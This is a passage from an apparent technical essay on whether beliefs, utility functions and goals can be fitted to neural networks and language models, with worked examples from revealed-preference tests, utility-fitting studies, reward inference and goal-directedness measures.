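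This still leaves a choice of prior. For example, a neuron with one input, a connection strength of $\ln 9$ and a threshold term of $-\ln 3$ settles at an activity of 0.75 when the input is on and 0.25 when it is off. On one reading, the cause is present half the time, and the input is on with probability 0.75 if the cause is present and 0.25 if it is absent. On another, the cause is present with probability 0.625, and the input is on with probability 0.9 if the cause is present and 0.5 if it is absent. Under both readings, Bayes' rule gives the cause a probability of 0.75 when the input is on and 0.25 when it is off. The input is on 50% of the time under the first reading and 75% under the second. But counting how often it is on would show which reading is right only if the network's prior had to match its surroundings, and the theory allows a network to have the wrong prior.

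*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* provides further evidence from how connections change with learning. The researchers grew neurons from rat cortex in a dish and stimulated them through 32 electrodes with patterns mixed from two hidden sources. Over time, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some to the other. The researchers fitted the model, including its prior, to part of the recordings and used it to predict how the responses and connections would develop. They also applied drugs that raised or lowered the neurons' excitability. This disrupted the separation of the sources, as a change of prior would in the model.

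These predictions could have failed, so the experiment shows much more than the theorem does. However, the results support the equation for the network, which makes the same predictions whether or not we call the threshold a prior. The Bayesian reading would add something to the equation if, for example, it predicted how the thresholds would shift when one source became more common.

### Transformers that learn from a prompt

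A *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, can learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its connection strengths. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and many have described it as Bayesian.

In one sense, describing a language model as Bayesian is uninformative, because the description fits whatever the model predicts. The model gives a probability for each next word, and multiplying these gives a probability for every complete text. If we treat each text as a possible world and these probabilities as the prior, the model's predictions follow exactly from Bayes' rule.

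Describing a neural network as Bayesian is more informative if the training data determine the prior. Suppose a transformer learns to predict coin tosses by minimizing log loss on many sequences, each from a different coin. The predictor with the lowest average loss is the Bayesian one whose prior is the actual mix of coins. If half of the coins land heads with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.8, then after nine heads in a row the network should give heads a probability of 0.80. If every bias is equally common, it should give 0.91. A researcher can calculate both figures before testing the network.

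In 2025 Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues used this idea in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They compared transformers with two Bayesian predictors. One predictor's prior covered only the tasks in the training set, and the other's covered the wider distribution those tasks came from. They then averaged the two predictors, using weights that depended on how well each fitted the training data and how complex it was. This average predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

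Nobody knows the corresponding prior for a commercial language model, so researchers have to estimate it from the model's answers. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, also from 2025, reports that language models often start with a biased view of a coin but then update on the tosses in the prompt roughly as Bayes' rule requires. As with the dots, many priors fit the first answer, so it would not be enough to predict the later ones. A second observation narrows down the priors. A model that starts with a 0.7 probability of heads might hold this view as weakly as if it had seen 7 heads and 3 tails, or as firmly as if it had seen 70 and 30. After ten tails, the weakly held probability should drop to 0.35 and the firmly held one only to 0.64.

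In 2024, Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes proposed a test that doesn't require estimating the prior. If the order of a coin's tosses carries no information, a Bayesian who has seen neither of the next two tosses must give both the same probability of heads. Suppose a model gives heads 0.6 now and would give 0.7 after seeing heads. After seeing tails it must give 0.45, because 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6. If it gives 0.5 instead, the average is 0.62, and no prior over the coin's bias can account for its answers. Falck and colleagues found violations of this kind in several language models and concluded that the models' in-context learning was not Bayesian.

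An interpreter could reply that the model's prior includes coins whose bias drifts upwards, which would make 0.62 for the second toss consistent. That reply commits the interpreter to further predictions, such as even higher probabilities for later tosses, unless the interpreter can choose a new kind of drift each time.

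## Utility functions fitted to the choices of language models

Without estimating a prior, Falck, Wang and Holmes showed that no prior over a coin's bias fitted a language model's answers. Economists have a similar test for utility functions, and since 2023 they have applied it to language models. AI safety researchers have gone on to fit particular utility functions and rewards to the models' answers.

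### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed how to tell whether a finite record of purchases fits a utility function. The record gives the prices on each shopping trip and the bundle of goods the buyer chose. If she chose bundle $x$ when she could have afforded bundle $y$, she revealed a preference for $x$ over $y$. The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) requires that if she revealed a preference for $x$ over $y$, directly or through a chain of such preferences, then $x$ cost at least as much as $y$ on the trip when she chose $y$.

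*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes the theorem as a test for AI systems. For a buyer who always wants more, a record of purchases fits some utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP. (The exact condition is slightly weaker, requiring only that near any bundle there is another she likes better.) Without this condition every record would pass the test, because a constant utility function makes every purchase optimal.

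Suppose a buyer faces prices of 1 and 2 for two goods and buys the bundle (1,2), one unit of the first good and two of the second. She spends 5, although (2,1) would have cost only 4. On the next trip the prices are 2 and 1, and she spends 5 on (2,1), although (1,2) would have cost only 4. On each trip she could have bought the other bundle and had money left to buy more, so if she always wants more, she must prefer each bundle to the other.

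Afriat turned the search for a utility function into a set of inequalities. Let $p_t$ be the prices on trip $t$ and $x_t$ the bundle taken. The record fits if there are numbers $u_t$, the utility of each bundle, and positive numbers $\lambda_t$, the value of an extra unit of money on each trip, such that for every pair of trips

$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x_s - x_t)$$

For this buyer, the inequalities are $u_2-u_1 \le -\lambda_1$ and $u_1-u_2 \le -\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which is impossible. When suitable numbers do exist, they give a utility function directly:

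$$U(x) = \min_t\,\big[u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x - x_t)\big]$$

On trip $t$, no bundle within the budget scores above $u_t$, and the bundle she took scores exactly that.

A record that passes the test rarely determines the utility function. Suppose another buyer takes (3,1) at the first prices and (1,3) at the second. Each time she spends 5, and the other bundle would have cost 7. With both values of $\lambda$ set to 1, the inequalities hold for both $u=(0,1)$ and $u=(1,0)$, so her purchases don't show which bundle she prefers.

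A record of two trips is also a weak test. Suppose a shopper with 5 to spend picks a random point on her budget line at each pair of prices. She fails only if she buys less than 5/3 units of the cheaper good both times. She has a one in three chance of doing this on each trip, so she passes eight times out of nine. A useful test therefore needs many trips, and its designer should work out how often random choices would pass.

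Economists usually measure how badly a record violates GARP with Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*. A rejected bundle counts as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the buyer spent, and the index is the largest $e$ at which the violations disappear. The first buyer scores 0.8, because the bundle she rejected cost 4 when she spent 5. A buyer who satisfies GARP scores 1. Andrews warns that a buyer can score 1 and still violate GARP if two bundles cost exactly the same. She might take (2,2) over (1,3) at prices of 1 and 1, where both cost 4, then take (1,3) for 7 at prices of 1 and 2, where (2,2) costs 6. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range makes such ties extremely unlikely.

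Even the first buyer could pass the test if the interpreter let her tastes change between trips, or counted the same bundle at different prices as different outcomes, as Maurice did with his evenings at home. GARP can rule out some patterns of choice because it requires a single utility function, defined only on quantities of goods, to explain all of a buyer's purchases.

### Budget tasks

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the earliest study of this kind, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods at stated exchange rates. The goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Each run consisted of 25 tasks with random prices, and there were 100 runs for each pair of goods. Depending on the pair, the average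 consistency score was between 0.997 and 0.999, and 81 to 95 of the 100 runs had no GARP violations. People given the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. The test could detect inconsistent choices, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random violated GARP.

However, GPT-3.5's consistency depended on the prompt. When the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, average scores fell to between 0.698 and 0.901, even though the budgets were the same. People's scores also fell, but by less. With the original wording, replacing a free choice of amounts with a list of 11 options lowered GPT-3.5's scores to between 0.780 and 0.908.

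In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the tasks on four later models. The table gives the average scores for choices between risky assets, with Chen and colleagues' results in the first row.

| Model | Standard format | Choice from a list | All 25 tasks in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.998 | 0.843 | not tested |
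| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.902 | 0.739 |

In the standard format, all four models scored significantly higher than random choice. Changing the format affected the two small models but had almost no effect on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. A utility function therefore describes the larger models' choices in these tasks well, but anyone interpreting the small models' choices would have to say which format reveals their preferences.

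High scores are less impressive because simple rules of thumb also earn them. A model that always put 50 points on each good would score 1, since this is the best choice for a buyer whose utility is the product of the two quantities. A model that put all its points on the cheaper good would also score 1. The test can't exclude either rule, and either might fail to carry over to choices outside the experiment. Andrews suggests using more goods and more budgets, which is easy with a language model. Andrews also proposes penalizing violations during training, but points out that a model with no violations could still have a terrible utility function.

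Results also vary between studies. Wang and colleagues found that giving a model a persona, such as an occupation or an age, had no significant effect on its consistency, but Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which expert personas such as "economist" substantially reduced consistency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. The survey still describes the tests as useful because they turn vague claims about a model's aims into claims that can be shown to be false.

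### Five hundred outcomes

Budget tasks cover only narrow choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to the preferences of 23 language models over 500 possible events. These ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers described two events as options A and B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only with a letter. They asked each question ten times with the events in each order and recorded how often the model chose each event.

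Because the answers varied, they used a *random-utility model*, in which the utility of each outcome fluctuates around an average. In the version they chose, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, outcome $x$ has a normally distributed utility with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. If $\Phi$ stands for the cumulative normal distribution, the language model should choose $x$ over $y$ with probability

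$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of one half. The model should choose the first over the second, and the second over the third, 84% of the time. It should choose the first over the third 98% of the time. An observer who has fitted the utilities to some comparisons can therefore predict others.

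The fit had 1,000 adjustable numbers, a mean and a variance for each of the 500 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues fitted them to 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, so each outcome appeared in about 36 comparisons. They chose most of these pairs because the outcomes seemed close in utility or had appeared in few comparisons so far. They then tested the fit on randomly chosen pairs they had held back.

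Even with a thousand free parameters, a utility function cannot fit most patterns of preference among 500 outcomes. Recording an arbitrary preference for every pair would take 124,750 bits, while a ranking takes only about 3,770, so nearly all patterns contain contradictions that no ranking can reproduce. The researchers also fixed the list of outcomes in advance and gave each outcome the same utility in every comparison. These rules exclude the utility function that Rohin Shah used to rationalize any policy.

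### Results that could have gone the other way

The study included several tests that a language model could have failed.

The utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of the held-back pairs for GPT-4o, but only 50.3%, about what chance would give, for a simulated model that answered at random. Across models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

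The models' preferences could have been cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. If a coin toss decided each preference, one in four sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than one in a hundred did.

The researchers also tested whether the utilities predicted choices between gambles. They fitted a utility to each lottery, such as an even chance of \$100 or nothing, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The typical gap was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between the gap and the exam score. The same trend appeared when the prompt described an uncertain event, such as an election, without giving probabilities.

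The lottery test is more demanding than the test for cycles. The scale of these utilities comes from how often a model changes its answer, so a difference of 1 corresponds to a certain degree of consistency. A ranking does not guarantee that the same scale will also give the right values for gambles. A model could maximize expected utility perfectly and still fail the test if its answers varied more for some kinds of outcome than for others and the fit did not capture this.

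In a further test, the researchers described 20 small processes, each with two starting states and two final states. In one of them, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. If a model values hard work only as a means to promotion, its utilities for the starting states should follow from its utilities for the two final states. Larger models came closer to this pattern. When the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that working hard made promotion less likely, the fit was much worse.

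These results are strong evidence against the larger models' answers being unrelated reactions, but they do not show that the models want the outcomes they rank highly. A model asked which of two cities is further north, for many pairs of cities, would also give consistent answers, and numbers fitted to some pairs would predict its answers for the others. That would show that the model knew some geography, not that it wanted to go north. A model might similarly rank events by how good they would sound to a typical reader, without using the ranking to decide anything else.

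### Order, wording and refusals

When two outcomes were close in value, even the larger models often gave the same letter regardless of the order of the options. GPT-4o tended to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues averaged the results from both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split. They argue that models answer this way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't let them say so directly. For example, when offered a car or a sum of money, GPT-4o always answered "A" if the sum was \$3,000, but chose the money if it was \$10,000 and the car if it was \$1,000. Averaging the orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out pairs for a wide range of models.

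In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found the same pattern. They asked twelve models to choose between investments with stated average returns and risks. When both options were the same investment, most of the models put nearly all their probability on one of the two letters labelling the options, although there was no reason to prefer either.

Always answering "A" can hide a weak preference too. Suppose the position adds 4 to a model's log odds of answering "A", and a preference for money over the car adds 1 when the money is option A and subtracts 1 when it is option B. The model then chooses the money 99% of the time when it comes first and 5% of the time when it comes second, for an average of 52%. Without the position effect, it would choose the money 73% of the time. Averaging the log odds instead of the percentages recovers the preference,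 since the log odds of choosing the money are 5 and −3, which average 1. Buchanan and Foster use this correction. They can read the log odds directly for models with public weights. With 20 sampled answers, the preference would look like indifference.

After the correction, the models' rankings were mostly stable. In sets of three investments where the first two choices implied a ranking, the third choice was consistent with it at least 95% of the time for eleven models and 86% of the time for the twelfth. The strength of the preferences was much less stable. Adding a third investment that was worse than both others should leave the odds between those two unchanged. On an index where 1 means no change, the twelve models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. GPT-4o scored 0.30, which corresponds to a nearly sixfold change in the odds.

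This is a problem for any conclusion that depends on the size of utility differences. Mazeika and colleagues used these differences to calculate "exchange rates" between human lives, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If the differences depend on which other options are offered, so does the rate. How to interpret the rate also depends on what the model believes. The researchers acknowledge that the prompts did not fix a common background, so a model that thinks cancer has already been cured may give little weight to the news that it has been. As in the models of perception, an unknown belief can then be mistaken for a preference.

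Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long passages about software. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these changes. This is good evidence that the general ranking does not depend on one prompt. But when outcomes differ as much as a kayak and an asteroid strike, the correlation can be high even if many outcomes with similar utilities change order.

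A forced choice also prevents a model from refusing to choose, as many people would on some of these questions. Mazeika and colleagues took a model's decisiveness as a sign that its preferences were complete. In decision theory, however, an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes also has complete preferences, while one that cannot compare them does not, and we cannot distinguish these cases from an answer of "A" or "B". GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked outright, but the pairwise prompt requires it to name one of the two. Buchanan and Foster measured how much probability each model gave to answers outside the menu. For most it was close to zero, but for Llama 3.1 70B it was about a quarter. Some of this may reflect formatting rather than reluctance. Offering "neither" as a third option would help separate refusal from indifference. Slightly improving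 one outcome would help further, because an indifferent model should then choose it, whereas a model that could not compare the two might still decline.

Language models seem to choose more consistently when they reason more. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but considerably fewer in models that used additional reasoning. Buchanan and Foster tested only models that answered immediately with a single letter.

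### Utilities on request

Mazeika and colleagues also told a model to answer as particular politicians. The utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. So one network can produce several structured sets of preferences, depending on the character named in the prompt. A utility function fitted without such an instruction describes the model's default character, and anyone using it to predict the model's behaviour under another prompt has to know whether that character persists. Andrews therefore recommends testing for consistency within one role at a time.

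Developers can also change a model's default preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the votes of simulated citizens, and its agreement with the citizens' majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Buchanan and Foster trained the same model towards two chosen attitudes to risk, and its later choices closely matched both targets. Their experiment also supports the method of measurement, because the method recovered preferences that the researchers had trained into the model.

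Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities predict answers to open questions, rather than only choices between two letters. For example, they asked which painting a model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. This check is useful because the model could have named any painting, but its answer is still a statement about a hypothetical case. A stricter test would give the model a task in which obtaining one outcome means giving up another, without mentioning preferences, and compare what it does with the ranking. We would have no reason to expect a model to pass this test if its earlier answers merely described a typical person's tastes.

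Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, came a little closer to ordinary use by studying what models say when honesty and kindness conflict. In one of their scenarios, someone has baked a cake that deserves between one and five stars and asks for an opinion. The model chooses among eight replies, such as calling the cake amazing or not amazing. The researchers assumed that the speaker maximizes a weighted sum of three utilities:

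$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

The first increases with how accurately a listener could infer the number of stars, and the second increases with the number of stars the listener would infer. The third is higher if the listener would think the speaker had struck a particular balance between honesty and kindness.

Fitting weights in this way leaves the interpreter much less freedom than assigning a separate utility to every reply. A model that calls a one-star cake terrible and one that calls it amazing get different weights, but for many patterns of replies, no weights fit well. The interpreter cannot improve a poor fit by reinterpreting the words, because the researchers asked each model separately whether a given word was true of a cake with a given number of stars. Measuring sensory noise separately in a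 study of perception serves the same purpose.

The fitted weights moved in the expected directions when the prompt asked for informative or kind replies, and models that reasoned before answering gave more weight to information. On held-out data, the squared error of the predictions averaged 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random. Beating this weak baseline shows that the fitted weights help predict the models' choices, but a comparison with a simpler rule, such as always choosing the reply closest to the truth, would better test whether the models weigh three separate goals.

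### Recovering the reward used in training

Researchers trained some language models on a known reward, so they can check a fitted utility function against it. Developers commonly adjust a model by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which the model learns to produce answers that earn a high reward, usually from a second network that predicts human ratings. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer that reward from the trained model's answers.

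A single answer to a prompt avoids one difficulty of the two-room world. Once the model has answered, nothing follows, so the observer cannot trade immediate reward against the value of later states. Training usually also includes a penalty for departing from the original model. If $\pi_0(o)$ is the original probability of answer $o$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best trained model gives it the probability

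$$\pi(o) \propto \pi_0(o)\,e^{R(o)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$R(o) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_0(o)} + \text{constant}$$

where the constant may differ between prompts. Suppose training raises the probability of a polite reply from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers that of a rude one from 0.8 to 0.2. With $\beta=1$, the polite reply must earn 2.77 more than the rude one. But the formula gives a reward for any pair of models that assign every answer some probability, even if the second is the result of random damage to the first. It describes what changed in training, and an observer needs a more restricted class of rewards to find out why.

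Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, restrict the reward to a weighted sum of the features with which a pretrained network represents an answer. They first trained several language models to be less toxic, using the score of a public toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired answers from the original and trained models and looked for weights $\theta$ under which the trained model's answer scored higher:

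$$\theta\cdot\big(h(o^+) - h(o^-)\big) \ge 0$$

Here $h$ gives the features of an answer, $o^+$ is an answer from the trained model, and $o^-$ is an answer from the original. Many sets of weights satisfy all the inequalities, including $\theta=0$, which gives every answer the same score. Standard methods rule out this solution by requiring a minimum difference in score, called a margin.

Patel and colleagues try to reduce the remaining ambiguity by focusing on "failures", the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. They add a second set of weights to correct these cases and require a larger margin for them. They prove that these extra requirements shrink the set of possible rewards.

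The proof shows less than it seems to, because multiplying a reward by a positive number changes its margins but not how it ranks answers. Suppose the weights (0.1, 1) give one difficult pair a difference of 0.1, and the method requires 1. Those weights fail, but (1, 10) pass and rank all answers in the same order. If a reward ranks every difficult pair correctly, however narrowly, some multiple of it meets any required margin. Up to scale, the extra requirements therefore exclude only rewards that treat a difficult pair as a tie. In practice the method also penalizes large corrective weights. This penalty can favour some rewards over others, but experiments would have to show whether it favours the right ones.

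Concentrating on failures could even make the result worse. The method assumes that the trained model's answer is better in every pair, but the trained model is sometimes rude where the original was polite. The true reward ranks such a pair contrary to this assumption, so a larger margin would push the inferred reward away from the true one. Patel and colleagues reduce the weight on failures as training goes on, to avoid fitting noise. When they have toxicity labels, they can also use them to find mistakes, but then the method relies on some of the information it is supposed to recover.

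They check the inferred reward against the known one in two ways. First, they measure the distance between the two with STARC, which disregards differences such as scale. Second, they train the original model again with the inferred reward and measure how toxic it is afterwards. They report that their method came closer to the known reward than standard inverse reinforcement learning, varied less between runs, and reduced toxicity almost as much as training with the known reward did.

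The direct comparison is the stricter of the two. A reward that only penalized swear words could also produce a less toxic model if most toxic answers in the test contained swear words. It would differ from the toxicity classifier on insults without swear words and friendly remarks with them, so pairs that included such answers would show which reward the method had found.

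## Scoring goal-directedness from behaviour and from internal states

A reward function may fit a system's behaviour but still explain it badly if a description without a goal fits better. For example, Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, which a goal of reaching the ground does not explain. Several researchers therefore ask how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than the alternatives do, rather than whether some goal fits.

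### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same system. A system described as a *device* turns inputs into outputs by a direct rule, while one described as an *agent* chooses outputs that optimise some function. A stone is easier to describe as a device. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is colder than the setting" is about as short as "keep the room near the setting". AlphaGo's move-proposing network can play Go well without looking ahead. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the agent description, "it chooses moves to win at Go", takes one line.

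The observer gives each type of description a prior probability of one half and applies Bayes' rule. Suppose agents, averaged over their possible goals, give the observed behaviour a probability of $M_g$, and devices, averaged over their possible rules, give it $M_d$. Then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

As with the left-turning machine's 1,024 possible sequences, spreading the prior over many possibilities counts against flexible explanations.

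Orseau and colleagues compared two explanations, agent and device, for the movements of a triangle on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent has one of the balloons as its goal and usually takes a shortest route to it. A device's move depends on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows more than $10^{14}$ different rules. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the evidence favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the evidence favoured a device by more than 200 million to 1. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because no device rule explained its path well. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps was classed as a device with probability 0.92, although it followed no rule. The method has only two categories, so it must put random behaviour in one of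 them.

In another run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned towards another. The evidence favoured a device by about $10^{12}$ to 1 if an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, but it favoured an agent by nearly $10^{15}$ to 1 if the agent could change its goal. The model penalised such changes by giving a switch at step $t$ a probability of only $1/(t+1)$.

The comparison also depends on keeping the list of goals short. If the list included an indicator reward for every device, every device could also be described as an agent. Orseau and colleagues met this problem when they considered a prior that penalizes long computations. Their framework does not penalize agents for planning, so under such a prior everything might look like an agent. They suggest correcting for this by counting the length of an agent's goal twice. That may restore the balance between agents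 and devices, but the verdict then depends on the choice of prior, and they describe the resulting probability as subjective.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random choice. They start from Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict what it does. A goal alone predicts little, because the system may pursue it well or badly. So for each expected utility that some policy could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it while choosing as randomly as possible in every other respect. These policies, one for each level of competence, form the set $\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}$. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) of a policy $\pi$ is the predictive success of the best of them, minus that of a uniform guess:

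$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}} E_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is a decision, $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes before making it, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of available actions.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse can smell which end. Suppose it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and the candidate utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The policies in the set have the form

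$$P(\text{towards the cheese}) = \frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ stands for competence. The best prediction comes from $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives exactly 0.8. Its average log probability is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2$, or −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess. The mouse's score is therefore 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that tosses a coin scores 0.

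A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because missing the cheese every time by chance is as unlikely as reaching it every time. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to distinguish the two mice can make the score negative for the one that avoids the cheese. Doubling the utility or adding a constant to it leaves the score unchanged, because $\beta$ adjusts to compensate.

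They also prove that a system always scores zero for a utility that its decisions cannot affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the set contains only the most random policy, the uniform guess. This is why the indifference recipe scores zero, as does Dennett's lectern, which has no other option. The fear recipe does not work either, because the observer computes expected utility in the actual environment rather than the one the system may believe in. The drawback is that a system with a clear goal and false beliefs can get a low score.

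### When the utility is unknown

If the observer doesn't know what the system wants, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. For the mouse, they might allow any function of whether it gets the cheese. Only three such functions are really different: liking cheese, disliking it and being indifferent. The table gives the scores of five mice for this class and for two others.

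| Mouse | Utility depends on getting the cheese | Utility depends on direction moved | Utility depends on both cheese position and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes left 80% of the time | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a narrow class of utility functions, the score distinguishes a mouse that follows the cheese from one that always goes left. In the last column it does not, because the class contains a suitable utility function for every policy. One such function is the logarithm of the policy, the degenerate reward from the two-room world. The score then equals $\ln 2$ minus the entropy of the mouse's choices, so it measures only how predictable the mouse is.

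MacDermott and colleagues point out that any measure of goal-directedness needs some way to avoid trivial rationalization. They leave the system's own actions out of the utility function, and mention a penalty for complicated utilities as an alternative. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model against the text it writes would be uninformative. However, excluding actions doesn't help if another variable records them, as the counter carried around the ring of three cells would.

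MacDermott and colleagues simulated a walker crossing a small grid to reach a goal beside a cliff, with a wind that sometimes blew it towards the edge. An optimal walker with a single goal square had a goal-directedness score of 37.8 for its true reward. With three goal squares, the score fell to 16.8, because more policies do well when the goal is larger, so success is weaker evidence of trying. They then used a small neural network to search for the utility function, defined on squares of the grid, that gave the highest score. With three goal squares, the score reached 33.6, because the walker always headed for the nearest ones and a narrower goal predicted this better. The highest-scoring utility function was therefore different from the reward for which the walker was optimal.

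One of their theorems gives another reason why a high score does not identify a final goal. If a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, then some utility function over tomorrow's events gives it a score at least as high as any utility function over next week's events. An observer can therefore detect a long-term aim without waiting for next week, but cannot tell from the score whether the system cares about tomorrow for its own sake.

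The score also depends on how the observer expects a competent system to make mistakes. A walker that acted at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 for the true reward, probably because some of its random steps led towards the cliff and the model of a competent walker gives serious mistakes a very low probability. Orseau and colleagues' agents make all mistakes with equal probability, so using them as the model would predict this walker better.

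### Willingness and ability

A low MEG score may mean that a system doesn't pursue the goal or that it pursues it without much skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has. For a given task with return $R$, they define

$$\text{GD} = \frac{E[R_\pi] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c \in \Pi_c} E[R_{\pi_c}] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

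where $\pi$ is the model's policy, $\pi_0$ acts at random, and $\Pi_c$ contains the policies open to a system with the model's abilities. A clumsy model that does its best scores 1, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a simulated world of three to five blocks. There were four tasks:

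- Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool whose readings have a typical error of 10%.
- Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- Build those two towers as well, while a fifth of the actions turn into random ones and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- Build two such towers without being told the heights.

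To estimate what a model could achieve in the two-block task, the researchers first asked it to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which a builder made errors of that size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers 17 cm and the model's own towers 16.6 cm. The model's gain over random towers is 1.6 cm and the simulated builder's is 2 cm, so the model's score is 1.6/2, or 0.8.

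Most of the models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of the task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but it took only one and built a poor tower. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made almost no mistakes when asked only to build a specified pair of towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the towers. They therefore scored lower on that task despite their higher ability.

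A model could also score high on goal-directedness without fully succeeding at the task. No model did the third task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to the maximum because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, and their order roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat in the two-block task, but it still fell short of its estimated best.

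Long conversations can make language models less accurate, which might have explained the results. Everitt and colleagues checked this by taking the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organize the whole task themselves, so conversation length was not the main cause.

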